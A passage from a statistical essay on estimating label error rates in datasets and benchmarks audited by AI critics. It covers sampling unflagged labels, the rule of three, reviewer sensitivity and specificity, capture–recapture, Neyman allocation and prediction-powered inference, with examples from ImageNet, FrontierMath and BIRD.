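When the original label was wrong, the workers also chose the critic's class more often than the experts did (205 cases to 165), while the experts said "neither" almost twice as often as the workers. One image that the workers got wrong showed a camel spider. Its label was "tick" and the critic proposed "scorpion", so the correct answer was "neither". People who have five seconds to choose between two labels tend to pick the less bad one.

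### Reviewing a sample of unflagged labels

In the example with 10,000 labels, the auditor draws 300 of the 9,000 unflagged labels. The draw has to be random because the first 300 in the file may all come from one rater or one week. Reviewers should also see these labels mixed in with flagged ones, as in the ImageNet review, because people who know the critic didn't flag a label may check it less carefully.

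Suppose the reviewers rule 6 of the 300 labels wrong. If they make no mistakes, the best estimate of u is 2 percent, and e is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068

or 6.8 percent. Chance could easily have produced 3 errors or 10, so the auditor needs an interval. An exact binomial interval asks which values of u are compatible with the sample. The upper limit of a 95 percent interval is the error rate at which a sample of 300 would contain 6 or fewer errors only 2.5 percent of the time:

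Σ C(300, j) · u^j · (1 − u)^(300 − j) = 0.025, summed from j = 0 to 6

The upper limit for u is about 4.3 percent. The lower limit, at which 6 or more errors would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time, is about 0.7 percent. With p fixed at 0.5, e lies between 5.7 and 8.9 percent. Before the auditor drew the sample, the range for e was 5 to 95 percent, so 300 reviews removed nearly all of the uncertainty. Reviewing four times as many labels and finding errors at the same rate would narrow the interval for u to about 1.3 to 3.0 percent.

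The share of errors that the critic catches is harder to estimate. If u is 2 percent, the unflagged labels contain 180 errors, so the critic has caught 500 of 680, or 74 percent. Across the interval for u, this share ranges from 56 to 88 percent. The range is wide because each error found in the sample adds 30 to the estimated number of missed errors, which is 0.3 percent of the dataset but a sixth of those 180 errors.

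Cronin and Vickers show that such estimates are unstable when a sample contains very few missed cases. In their cancer example, finding 1 missed cancer among the 40 biopsies instead of 2 raises the scan's estimated sensitivity from 77 to 87 percent, and finding none raises it to 100 percent. They also cite a real study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent because the verified patients happened to include no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the estimate to 70 percent.

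They add that estimates can be unreliable even when the study is large overall. They simulated a screening program with 5,000 participants, 10 percent of whom were selected for the definitive test, and repeated the selection five times. The number of missed cases found ranged from 0 to 4. Estimates of overall accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and the true value was 0.75. Reliability depends on how many missed cases are found, so an auditor who has reviewed 1,000 flags and 40 unflagged labels still knows very little about what the critic misses.

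### When the sample contains no errors

Sometimes the reviewers find nothing wrong in the unflagged sample. The estimate of u is then zero, but the true share may not be. As with random tests that all miss a bug, the chance that n random labels are all right is (1 − u)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest u that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

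By an approximation called the rule of three, an auditor who checks 300 unflagged labels and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of the unflagged labels are wrong. In the running example, e would then be at most 5.9 percent.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who described new keyhole operations as safe because no patient in their series had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, such injuries could still have been occurring in anything from 0.4 to 12 percent of operations. The approximation works well even for fairly small samples. For 20 patients, it gives a limit of 15 percent, close to the exact limit of 14 percent.

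A recent audit of AI-made labels has the same weakness. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) needed reference labels for 23 clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. The labels record details such as the trial's main objectives and the schedule of visits. One human annotator and two language models each proposed a version of every label. GPT-5 was then given the protocol and the three proposals, with their sources hidden, and wrote the final label and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

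Babaeipour and colleagues used a confidence score as the critic. Two experts divided the 40 lowest-scoring labels between them and confirmed 35 as correct. Both experts also reviewed 24 labels drawn at random from the rest and confirmed them all. From these results, the researchers estimate that their labels are about as accurate as fully manual double-blind annotation.

A clean sample of 24 is too small to support this. The upper limit is

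1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

so nearly 12 percent of the remaining labels could be wrong. (A two-sided interval like the one for the 300 labels would extend to 14 percent.) If the true error rate were 5 percent, a sample of 24 would still come out clean 29 percent of the time. Reducing the limit to 5 percent would take 59 labels without an error, and reducing it to 1 percent would take about 300.

The sample is only weak evidence that the high-confidence labels are better than the low-confidence ones. The experts rejected five labels, all among the 40 low-confidence labels they reviewed. If both groups had the same error rate, all five would still fall among those 40 about 9 percent of the time. GPT-5's confidence scores may well be informative, but confirming that would take stronger evidence than this review.

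The rule of three also assumes that the reviewers would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from its absence. If the two experts would catch 80 percent of wrong labels, the upper limit rises from just under 12 percent to about 15 percent. They may have caught fewer than 80 percent if they read GPT-5's answer before forming their own.

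### Why specificity matters most among unflagged labels

So far the reviewers in the 10,000-label example have been perfect. Suppose instead that their sensitivity is 80 percent and Sp is 100 percent, for both flagged and unflagged labels. Then every label they ruled wrong is wrong, but they missed a fifth of the errors. Correcting each group separately for reviewer error gives a p of 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5 percent and a u of 0.02 / 0.80 = 2.5 percent, so e is 8.5 percent.

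Now suppose that Sp is 98 percent, so the reviewers wrongly reject one correct label in 50. In a sample of 300 correct labels, they would rule 6 wrong on average, which is as many as they ruled wrong in the unflagged sample. The estimate of u falls to zero because false confirmations account for all 6.

| Assumed Sp | p | u | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| 99% | 62.0% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
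| 98% | 61.5% | 0% | 6.2% |

The same two-point change in Sp barely affects p, because false confirmations come only from correct labels and there are few of those among the flags. About 380 of the 1,000 flagged labels are correct, so an error rate of 2 percent produces about 8 false confirmations among 500. Nearly all of the 9,000 unflagged labels are correct, so if the reviewers looked at all of them, the same error rate would produce about 180 false confirmations, and there might be few real errors among the confirmations.

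The share of false confirmations among all labels ruled wrong is

(1 − u)(1 − Sp) / [u·Se + (1 − u)(1 − Sp)]

Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of wrong labels (sensitivity) and accept 98 percent of correct ones (specificity). If half of the labels they check are wrong, about 2 percent of the errors they report are actually correct labels. If only 1 percent are wrong, that share rises to about 71 percent. Reviewers whose reports are reliable on flagged labels can therefore produce a mostly false list of errors when they check unflagged ones.

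For ImageNet, mistaken rulings against correct labels cast more doubt on the low estimate than on the high one. Suppose the experts caught every error but also wrongly ruled against 2 percent of correct labels. The share of unflagged images with any kind of error would fall from 16 to about 14 percent, and the estimate for the whole dataset from about 19 to 17 percent. But if all those mistaken rulings were corrections, the share of unflagged images needing a correction would fall from 3.2 to 1.2 percent, and the overall rate from 4.8 to 2.8 percent.

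A specificity of 98 percent is hard to distinguish from 100 percent by testing reviewers. By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 150 correct labels, all accepted by the reviewers, to show that Sp is at least 98 percent. It takes less work to have someone else examine the 6 unflagged labels that the reviewers ruled wrong. If only 3 turn out to be wrong, the estimate of u halves.

Sensitivity may also differ between the two groups, which pushes the estimate the other way. Reviewers usually see a critique for flagged labels but not for unflagged ones. Suppose they catch 80 percent of errors with a critique and 40 percent without, and make no false confirmations. The 6 errors in 300 then imply that u is 5 percent rather than 2.5, and e rises from 8.5 to 10.8 percent. If reviewers judge the two groups under different conditions, each group needs its own estimates of Se and Sp.

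## How can errors missed by both critic and reviewers be estimated?

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged labels reveals only the errors that reviewers notice. If they overlook most errors, the dataset will look much cleaner than it is. This probably happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. Each problem's label is a stored answer and a script that checks submissions against it.

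### FrontierMath before and after its corrections

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for mistakes and ambiguities. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors requiring correction in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7 percent, counting fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and faults in the answer key or checking script. In 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of problems.

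On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these flags were valid and promised new scores after "a thorough human review". The corrected version came out on June 12. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, a total of 147, or 42 percent of the original 350.

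Readers can't tell from these announcements whether the human reviewers saw the AI's reasoning, how many people judged each problem, or how many flags they rejected. The totals don't give a confirmation rate either. A third of 350 is about 117, so roughly 30 or more of the changed problems weren't among those flagged by May 11. The AI review may have continued after the notice, or people may have found more faults themselves.

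It is also unclear what counted as an error. The May notice mentions "fatal errors", while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the corrections addressed "small but critical errors". Both descriptions suggest faults that could cause a correct solver to be marked wrong, but Epoch gives no breakdown by type.

If 42 percent of the problems were already wrong in 2024, and the second reviewers made no false accusations, the share they found equals the error rate multiplied by their sensitivity. So

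Se = 0.05 / 0.42 ≈ 0.12

and they caught roughly one error in eight. With the 7 percent figure, it would be one in six.

### Is this comparison fair to the earlier reviewers?

Chance can't explain the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues don't give the size of the subsample, but if it had only 20 problems and 42 percent of all problems were wrong, perfect reviewers would find one error or none about 3 times in 10,000.

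The problems weren't all the same, though, and the newer ones may have had more errors. The 2024 announcement used a version from October of that year, while Our World in Data reproduces a description of version 1 that dates its problem sets to February and July 2025. The high rate isn't due to the July set, 50 exceptionally hard problems called Tier 4. Epoch changed 128 of the other 300 problems, or 43 percent.

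The definition of an error may matter more. By October 2025, at least one model had reached the stored answer on 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Lucky guesses are very unlikely, because the answers are typically large numbers or complicated expressions. So at most 125 of the 290, or 43 percent, could plausibly have had a wrong stored answer, which is almost exactly the share that Epoch later changed. If every change had fixed a wrong answer, nearly all the unsolved problems would have been faulty, leaving hardly any that were simply too hard. It seems more likely that some changes fixed the wording of problems whose intended answers the models could already work out. A reviewer in 2024 might have approved some of those problems.

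Even if only 25 percent of the problems had faults by the 2024 standard, the second reviewers would have caught only one in five of them, and any errors that the 2026 review missed would lower that share. The second reviews therefore almost certainly missed most of the errors. The one-in-eight figure is rough, however, and it is a poor guide to how the same mathematicians would rule on a flag, because they had to find faults in very hard problems largely unaided, whereas the 2026 reviewers could start from an AI's specific complaint.

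### Why a larger sample wouldn't have helped

If reviewers find errors in 5 percent of a sample and every error they report is real, the true error rate could be 10 percent (if they catch half of the errors) or 40 percent (if they catch one in eight). Reviewing ten times as many problems would measure the 5 percent more precisely but wouldn't show which true rate is correct.

The confidence intervals from random samples account only for sampling error. They put an upper limit on the errors that these reviewers would recognize, and the total could be much higher. To get an upper limit on the true error rate, an auditor also needs a lower limit on the reviewers' sensitivity.

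### Capture–recapture with two critics

Comparing two incomplete searches of the same dataset can show how much both missed. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of rooftop solar panel registries, describes how demographers do this with two independent, imperfect counts of a population. Ecologists do it by marking the fish they catch, releasing them and counting how many reappear in the next catch.

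Suppose reviewers confirm 400 errors found by critic A and 300 found by critic B, and 150 of these are the same errors. B found 150 of A's 400, or 37.5 percent. If B finds that share of all errors, and its total is 300, there must be 300 / 0.375 = 800 errors. In general,

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each critic found and m is the number both found. Together the critics found 400 + 300 − 150 = 550 different errors, so an estimated 250 escaped both.

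Two critics are enough for this estimate, although two reviewers couldn't establish the true share of errors among flagged labels. The reviewers have supposedly removed the critics' false claims, so only three unknowns remain (the number of errors and each critic's chance of finding one), and they can be calculated from three counts.

*Context Engineering* (2026) calls this formula the Lincoln–Petersen estimator and notes its use in software inspections. An auditor needs to know which critic found which error, so a team that merges its critics' flags into one list can no longer make the calculation. For two inspectors, *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) states that the method needs the number of defects that each found alone and the number that both found.

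The critics must also have examined the same labels under the same definition of an error. Reviewers' mistakes can push the estimate down or up:

- If a tenth of each critic's confirmed errors are really correct labels, and none of these are among the 150 shared ones, the true counts are 360, 270 and 150. The estimate should have been 648, so false confirmations raised it to 800.
- If the reviewers instead reject a fifth of all real errors, regardless of who flagged them, 800 real errors produce counts of 320, 240 and 120. The formula then gives 640.

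In the second case, the formula correctly estimates how many errors these reviewers would confirm. It accounts for errors the critics miss but not for errors the reviewers miss. Dividing 640 by the reviewers' sensitivity of 0.8 gives 800 again, but the auditor has to get the 0.8 from another source.

### When both critics find the same easy errors

The formula also assumes that B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. This assumption usually fails when some errors are easier to find than others. The critics in the next table search for 1,400 errors, most of which are hard to find.

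| | Errors | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 160 | 150 | 120 | 10 |
| Hard | 1,200 | 240 | 150 | 30 | 840 |
| All | 1,400 | 400 | 300 | 150 | 850 |

The bottom row has the same counts as before, so the estimate is again 800 errors, with 250 missed, but the critics actually missed 850. B found 37.5 percent of the errors that A found but only 15 percent of those that A missed, because A found most of the easy ones. Examining more data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

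Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right answers, 200 and 1,200. But this requires sorting the errors by difficulty, and only errors already found can be sorted. Grouping by something visible, such as question type, may help a little.

AI critics probably find many of the same easy errors. In an October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI divided its FrontierMath runs into six groups, mostly by model. Of the 165 problems solved at least once, 140 were solved in two or more groups, even though the models came from different developers. A critic that checks a stored answer by solving the problem will tend to find errors in problems that other models can also solve. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only model that could search the web, which solved 14 problems that no other group solved. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 added only one such problem. An auditor who wants a more independent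 second critic may therefore benefit more from choosing one with different tools than one from a different developer.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) divides capture–recapture models for software bugs into four types, depending on whether they assume that all bugs are equally easy to find and all testers equally good at finding them. In its worked example, six batches of reports contained 12 different bugs, 7 of which appeared in only one batch. The predicted total was 24, because having so many bugs that appear only once suggests that others remain unseen. An auditor with several critics could use the same method, but would still have to assume how difficulty varies among errors that nobody has found.

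Critics can also overlap too little. If one specializes in arithmetic and the other in missing assumptions, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. If they find none of the same errors, the formula divides by zero. *Crowdtesting* (2018) sets the total to n₁ + n₂ in this case. This assumes that no bugs remain, although the lack of overlap suggests that many do.

### Errors that neither critic can find

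If the table also included 3,000 errors that neither critic could ever detect, none of the three counts would change, so the estimate would still be 800 when the dataset contained 4,400. An error can affect the overlap only if it has some chance of being found.

Critics trained on the faulty labels are especially likely to miss such errors. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in a standard benchmark for sorting documents into categories such as letters and invoices. They found about 10.5 percent of the labels wrong. Yet the best reported model agrees with the benchmark's labels 98.8 percent of the time. If the test labels have about the same error rate as the rest, the model repeats the wrong label on at least 9.3 percent of test pages, which is nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. A critic that used this model and flagged any label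 differing from its answer would miss all of those.

A second model trained on the same data would probably learn many of the same mistakes. The two critics could then flag many of the same errors, and the formula would give a low estimate of how many remained. Near-duplicates make this worse, because 35.2 percent of the test pages have a close copy in the training data, and that copy may carry the same wrong label. Larson and Leach judged the pages against written category definitions, which the original release lacked. That gave them evidence the models didn't have, although it also means some labels broke rules nobody had written down when the dataset was released.

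For the same reason, finding fewer new errors on each pass is only weak evidence that few remain. *Context Engineering* argues that two or three structured review passes capture nearly all defects in a document, and cites as evidence that findings converge. But findings will also converge when nobody making the passes can detect the defects that are left.

Applications of capture–recapture to benchmark labels are hard to find. The method's estimate could mislead people who read it as the total number of errors. When critics tend to find the same easy errors, as seems usual for language models, the estimate is better treated as a probable minimum.

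### Planted errors and fresh annotation

Planted errors can serve as the marked fish in a capture-recapture estimate. If a critic catches 300 real errors and 60 of 80 planted ones, its catch rate on planted errors is 75 percent, and the estimate is 300 / 0.75 = 400 real errors. But planted errors include only the kinds of mistakes somebody thought of planting, and the real ones may be subtler. If the critic catches only half of the real errors, the true number is 600.

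*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trained a detector on artificial errors in image datasets and then used it to find real ones. In 200 random images from the ADE20K dataset, the team confirmed at least 21 real errors. They don't claim to have found them all, and they say that ADE20K's 150 classes made the results difficult to review. Training on artificial errors therefore helped the detector find real ones, but this doesn't show how many it missed.

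Faulty items that people have already identified provide a similar test. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes SOOHAK, a benchmark with 99 problems that contain contradictions or lack a clear answer. No tested model recognized even half of them as flawed, and more computing power helped models solve sound problems but not spot flawed ones. The models had to notice the flaws while trying to solve the problems, so a critic told to look for flaws might do better, as might newer models. Still, a critic that audits a benchmark by solving its problems may confidently answer a question that has no answer.

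Annotating the data again from scratch can reveal errors that a critic missed, including kinds nobody would have planted. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) studied objects that annotators had failed to mark in images. The original labels had missed between 18 and 49 percent of objects, depending on choices such as whether very small ones counted. The error detectors missed up to 66 percent of the potentially recoverable omissions. The new annotators can overlook objects too, so this comparison gives only a minimum for what the detectors missed.

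### Later audits with stronger models

Repeating an audit with a better critic shows directly that the earlier audit missed errors. Zhou and colleagues ran their critic on 298 database questions from BIRD, first with four older or cheaper models and then with four stronger ones. They also scored two other critics' verdicts on the same questions for comparison.

| Critic | Errors found, of 166 | Correct queries flagged, of 132 |
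|---|---|---|
| SQLDriller | 102 | 48 |
| SAR-Agent (the critic from the BIRD Mini-Dev audit) | 138 | 25 |
| SALUS, older or cheaper models | 143 | 31 |
| SALUS, stronger models | 154 | 15 |

The stronger models found at least 11 errors that the weaker ones missed, and wrongly flagged half as many correct queries. They found 93 percent of the 166 errors that people had confirmed, but not necessarily 93 percent of all errors in these questions. Of the 166, 98 entered the test set because BIRD's maintainers had already changed those queries. Two doctoral students judged every item, initially agreeing on 86 percent, and professors settled the rest. If both students overlooked an error, the query would count as correct, and a critic that flagged it would be scored as wrong.

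The critics also had trouble with some of the same types of error. When tables in a database contradicted each other, SALUS with the stronger models found 4 of 7 errors, compared with 127 of 134 where the query itself was wrong. SAR-Agent found 5 of those 7 and SQLDriller 3. Seven cases are few, but the difference may arise because models that query the same faulty data can agree on the same faulty result. Running another model on that database wouldn't remove the problem.

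When a stronger critic finds hardly any new errors, either few remain or both critics miss the same ones. Each repeat audit therefore gives a better minimum for the number of errors, but no maximum.

### Error reports from users

Dataset users notice errors that no planned audit looked for, but only in the items they happen to examine. BIRD's maintainers released a revision in November 2025, after a review by doctoral students and engineers that drew on a year of user feedback. The revision changed only 21 of the 68 wrong items in Zhou and colleagues' random sample.

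Changing an item doesn't always fix it. Zhou and colleagues judged the same 200 sampled questions again after the revision. Based on their published accuracy figures, 69 were wrong, compared with 68 before. Some edits must have failed or introduced new errors, unless the reviewers had become stricter. Across the whole development set, the estimated error rate fell only from about 39 to 37 percent, a drop well within the uncertainty of either estimate.

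A lack of error reports is even weaker evidence that FrontierMath's problems are correct. Epoch offered a bounty for errors, but it has published only a dozen of the problems, so few outsiders could check the rest. In October 2025, 2 percent of the problems had known errors, but that figure included only the few errors found by then. Estimating an error rate from the number of reports requires knowing how many people checked each item and how carefully.

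### What a high score rules out

A model's score can sometimes put an upper limit on the remaining errors. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 of the corrected FrontierMath and 88 percent on Tier 4. Since a wrong solution is very unlikely to match the stored answer, at most about 13 percent of the stored answers in Tiers 1–3 should still be wrong. Unlike capture–recapture, this limit covers errors that no critic or reviewer has noticed.

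The estimate depends on the model and the answer key not sharing mistakes. Epoch hasn't said which models assisted its review. If a similar model helped correct an answer, the model and the key could agree on a wrong result. A matching answer also doesn't prove that the problem was clearly worded.

The argument fails completely for most yes-or-no labels. If a comment is wrongly labeled "toxic" and a model also gets it wrong, the model's answer must match the label because there is only one possible wrong answer.

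## How should a limited number of expert reviews be spent?

An auditor with only a few hundred expert reviews has to choose between repairing labels and estimating the error rate. To repair as many labels as possible, reviewers should look at the ones most likely to be wrong. An estimate of the error rate depends mostly on labels that nobody suspects, because there are so many of them.

Suppose the auditor can pay for 600 reviews of the dataset with 10,000 labels and 1,000 flags. The auditor guesses that 50 percent of flagged labels and 5 percent of unflagged ones are wrong. If so, the dataset contains 500 + 450 = 950 errors, and its true error rate e is 9.5 percent. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes.

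### Two ways to spend 600 reviews

If reviewers check only flagged labels, they find about 300 errors, which the team can fix. But they learn nothing about u, the error share among unflagged labels, so e could still be anywhere from about 5 to 95 percent.

To estimate e, the auditor can draw random labels from each group separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling, and put the two error shares into the formula for e. With n₁ flagged and n₂ unflagged reviews, the variance of the estimate is

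0.1² · p(1 − p)/n₁ + 0.9² · u(1 − u)/n₂

In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out which division of the reviews makes this variance smallest. Under Neyman allocation, each group gets reviews in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. For right-or-wrong labels, the standard deviation is the square root of the error share times one minus the error share:

- flagged: 1,000 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 500
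- unflagged: 9,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 1,962

The flagged group therefore gets 500/2,462 of the 600 reviews, or about 122, and the unflagged group gets the other 478. Reviewers find about 85 errors, 61 in the flagged group and 24 in the unflagged group. The standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the 95 percent margin is about ±2 points. A simple random sample of 600 labels has a standard error of √(0.095 × 0.905/600), or 1.2 points, and a margin of about ±2.3 points.

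| Reviews of flagged and unflagged labels | Errors found | Margin for e |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 0 | 300 | none, because u is unknown |
| 400 and 200 | 210 | 2.8 points |
| 300 and 300 | 165 | 2.3 points |
| 122 and 478 (Neyman) | 85 | 2.0 points |
| About 60 and 540 (simple random sample) | 57 | 2.3 points |

An even split seems best for most audits. It estimates e as precisely as a simple random sample and finds nearly three times as many errors.

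### Why stratifying helps so little here

Stratifying removes only the uncertainty that comes from differences between the groups. In this dataset, the variance of a single label's status (1 if wrong, 0 if right) is about 0.086. Within the two groups it averages 0.068, so stratifying by the critic's flags removes only about a fifth of the variance. Nearly half of the errors are among the unflagged labels, where one label in twenty is wrong and the flags don't help identify which.

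Dividing the reviews by Neyman's rule helps a little more. But the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the variance, so even a 30 percent reduction in variance cuts it by only 0.3 or 0.4 points. The saving looks better in reviews, since a simple random sample would need about 850 to match the Neyman margin.

Neyman allocation would help more with a better critic. If 90 percent of flagged labels and 0.5 percent of unflagged ones were wrong, it would give a margin of about 0.75 points, and a simple random sample would need ten times as many reviews to match it. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, found a similar range of savings when they estimated the accuracy of image classifiers. Stratifying by a model's predictions didn't reduce the number of human labels needed on one dataset,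 but cut it to about a tenth on another.

Neyman allocation requires guesses about the error shares before the reviews begin, but bad guesses do little harm. An auditor who guessed that u was 1 percent would assign 215 reviews to flagged labels and 385 to unflagged ones. If u were really 5 percent, the margin would be 2.1 points instead of 2.0, and the estimate would still be unbiased. The auditor can also adjust the division as rulings come in, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) does by updating its estimate of how much the labels in each group vary.

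### Reviewing the worst-looking labels first

Many critics score each label, so reviewers can start with the most suspicious ones. This is a good way to repair a dataset, since the experts in the Nahum study upheld flags more often when the models were more confident. But it is a mistake to apply the results from the most suspicious labels to the rest.

Suppose a critic flags 1,000 labels, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers check the 200 highest-scoring flags and find 160 errors, or 80 percent. Applying that rate to all 1,000 flags would predict 800 errors, which is too many because only 340 of the other 800 flagged labels are wrong. Similarly, the physicians' results on MedCalc-Bench don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because the physicians reviewed labels with large disagreements.

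An auditor can favor suspicious labels and still get an unbiased estimate, provided that every label has a known chance of selection above zero. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each ruling by that chance:

ê = (1/N) · Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the reviewed labels

Here N is the number of labels in the dataset, Yᵢ is 1 if the reviewers rule label i wrong and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the auditor selected label i for review. An error found among labels with a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four, because three similar errors probably went unreviewed.

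In the running example, the auditor could review all 200 top-scoring flags, a random 200 of the other 800, and a random 200 of the 9,000 unflagged labels.

| Group | Chance of selection | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 200 flags | 1 | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Other 800 flags | 1/4 | 85 | 4 | 340 |
| 9,000 unflagged labels | 1/45 | 10 | 45 | 450 |
| All | | 255 | | 950 |

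The weighted total gives the correct error rate of 9.5 percent, whereas dividing 255 errors by 600 reviews would give 42.5 percent. The margin is about 2.8 points, the same as for the 400-and-200 split in the earlier table, but reviewers find 45 more errors.

Large weights make an estimate sensitive to single errors. One extra error among the 200 unflagged labels would raise the estimate of e by 0.45 points. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that weights can become extreme when the scores used to select items are noisy or badly calibrated. If the critic's score gave a mislabeled item a one-in-a-thousand chance of review and the auditor drew it, that item would count as a thousand errors.

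*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by mixing two selection rules. Most reviews go to groups that are large and uncertain, and the rest go to labels chosen at random, so every label has some chance of selection. On 33,403 species labels from wildlife records in Kenya, the method needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee.

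Both methods give an interval that stays valid if the auditor looks at it after every review and stops once it is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals don't allow this, and the guarantee usually requires extra reviews. A conventional approximate interval needed 1,481 reviews on the Kenyan data, so comparing with 4,021 overstates the saving over common practice. On two of the other three datasets that Lin and colleagues tried, the conventional interval needed fewer reviews than theirs, although they calculated the conventional one using the true variance, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

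Some errors also matter more than others. The Kenyan records are used to compute a biodiversity score that can determine payments to landowners, and mislabeling cattle as lions could raise that score a lot. The score was 8.16 with the submitted labels but 4.94 with the experts' corrected labels. Lin and colleagues therefore assign more reviews to labels whose correction could change the score. Someone auditing a benchmark could similarly favor items that determine which of two models ranks higher, as long as they record the selection probabilities.

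### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines model verdicts on a large number of labels with human rulings on a small random sample. The estimator of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, is

ê = (1/N) · Σ Fᵢ − (1/n) · Σ (Fⱼ − Yⱼ)

where F is 1 if the model calls a label wrong, and Y is 1 if the reviewer does. The auditor starts with the share of all N labels that the model calls wrong, then subtracts the amount by which the model overstated the error rate on the n reviewed labels. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

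Suppose a random sample of 600 labels happens to include 72 flagged ones instead of the expected 60. Reviewers find 36 errors among those 72 and 26 among the other 528, so 62 of 600 labels, or 10.3 percent, are wrong. This is too high because the sample contains too many flagged labels. Prediction-powered inference gives

0.10 − (72 − 62)/600 ≈ 0.083

which is too low. The formula corrects for the surplus flags as if every flag were an error, but only half of them are.

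Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that controls how much the model's verdicts count:

ê = (1/n) · Σ Yⱼ + λ · [(1/N) · Σ Fᵢ − (1/n) · Σ Fⱼ]

Setting λ to 0 leaves out the model's verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. When there are far more model verdicts than human rulings, the best λ is the covariance of Y and F divided by the variance of F. For yes-or-no verdicts this equals p − u, which here is 0.45. The estimate becomes 0.103 + 0.45 × (0.10 − 0.12), or 9.4 percent, close to the true 9.5 percent.

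Over many such samples, the margin is about 2.5 points for the original formula, 2.3 for the human rulings alone and 2.1 with the best λ. Adding this critic's verdicts at full weight is therefore worse than ignoring them. The tuned version does about as well as sampling flagged and unflagged labels in proportion to their numbers, because both methods prevent a surplus of flagged labels from distorting the result. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that the difference estimator performed about as well as plain weighting once they stratified the sample.

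The claim in the *PPI++* abstract that its intervals "always improve" on those from human labels alone holds only for large samples (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *No Free Lunch*). The auditor has to estimate λ from the same few human rulings, and with a weak model the error in λ can add more error than the model's verdicts remove. For the verdicts to help with normally distributed data and n reviews, the correlation between model and human judgments must exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 reviews and 0.04 for 600. The threshold for yes-or-no data has to be calculated separately, but the correlation in the running example is about 0.46, so tuning λ should be safe with 600 reviews.

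Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine model verdicts with unequal selection probabilities:

ê = (1/N) · Σ [Fᵢ + (Yᵢ − Fᵢ) · ξᵢ/πᵢ]

The sum covers all N labels, and ξᵢ is 1 if the auditor reviewed label i and 0 otherwise. Every label contributes the model's verdict, and each reviewed label adds a weighted correction. Zrnic and Candès concentrate reviews on the labels where the model is unsure, because those verdicts probably need the largest corrections.

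This rule sets almost the opposite priorities from a repair queue. If a critic is 99 percent sure that a label is wrong, someone repairing the dataset should check it first, but someone estimating e learns little from checking it, provided that the critic's confidence is well founded. A critic that shares the raters' mistakes will confidently approve wrong labels, and the rule will rarely send those to a reviewer, which is a good reason to reserve some reviews for labels chosen at random.

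All these formulas treat the reviewers' rulings as true, so the result still needs correcting for reviewer error.

### Guided relabeling of FOLIO and MALLS

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* tests how much model verdicts can reduce the work of repairing these two logic datasets. Two reviewers first checked every item in a sample from each dataset, each reviewing half and cross-checking the other's half. They found 117 wrong formulas among 275 FOLIO items and 42 among 100 MALLS items. Because both reviewers read all 375 items, this took 750 readings, or nearly five per error found.

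The team used the answer key from the full audit to simulate a faster method. Gemma 4 read each English sentence and its formula, and labeled the formula correct, incorrect or uncertain. If it labeled the formula incorrect or uncertain, it also wrote a replacement, which went into the dataset immediately. A simulated reviewer who never made mistakes then checked any malformed model outputs, followed by the items labeled uncertain, then incorrect, then correct.

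FOLIO reached 90 percent accuracy after the simulated reviewer had checked about 20 percent of the items, and MALLS after about 5 percent. Reviewing the original items in random order would have required checking 76 percent of either dataset to reach the same accuracy.

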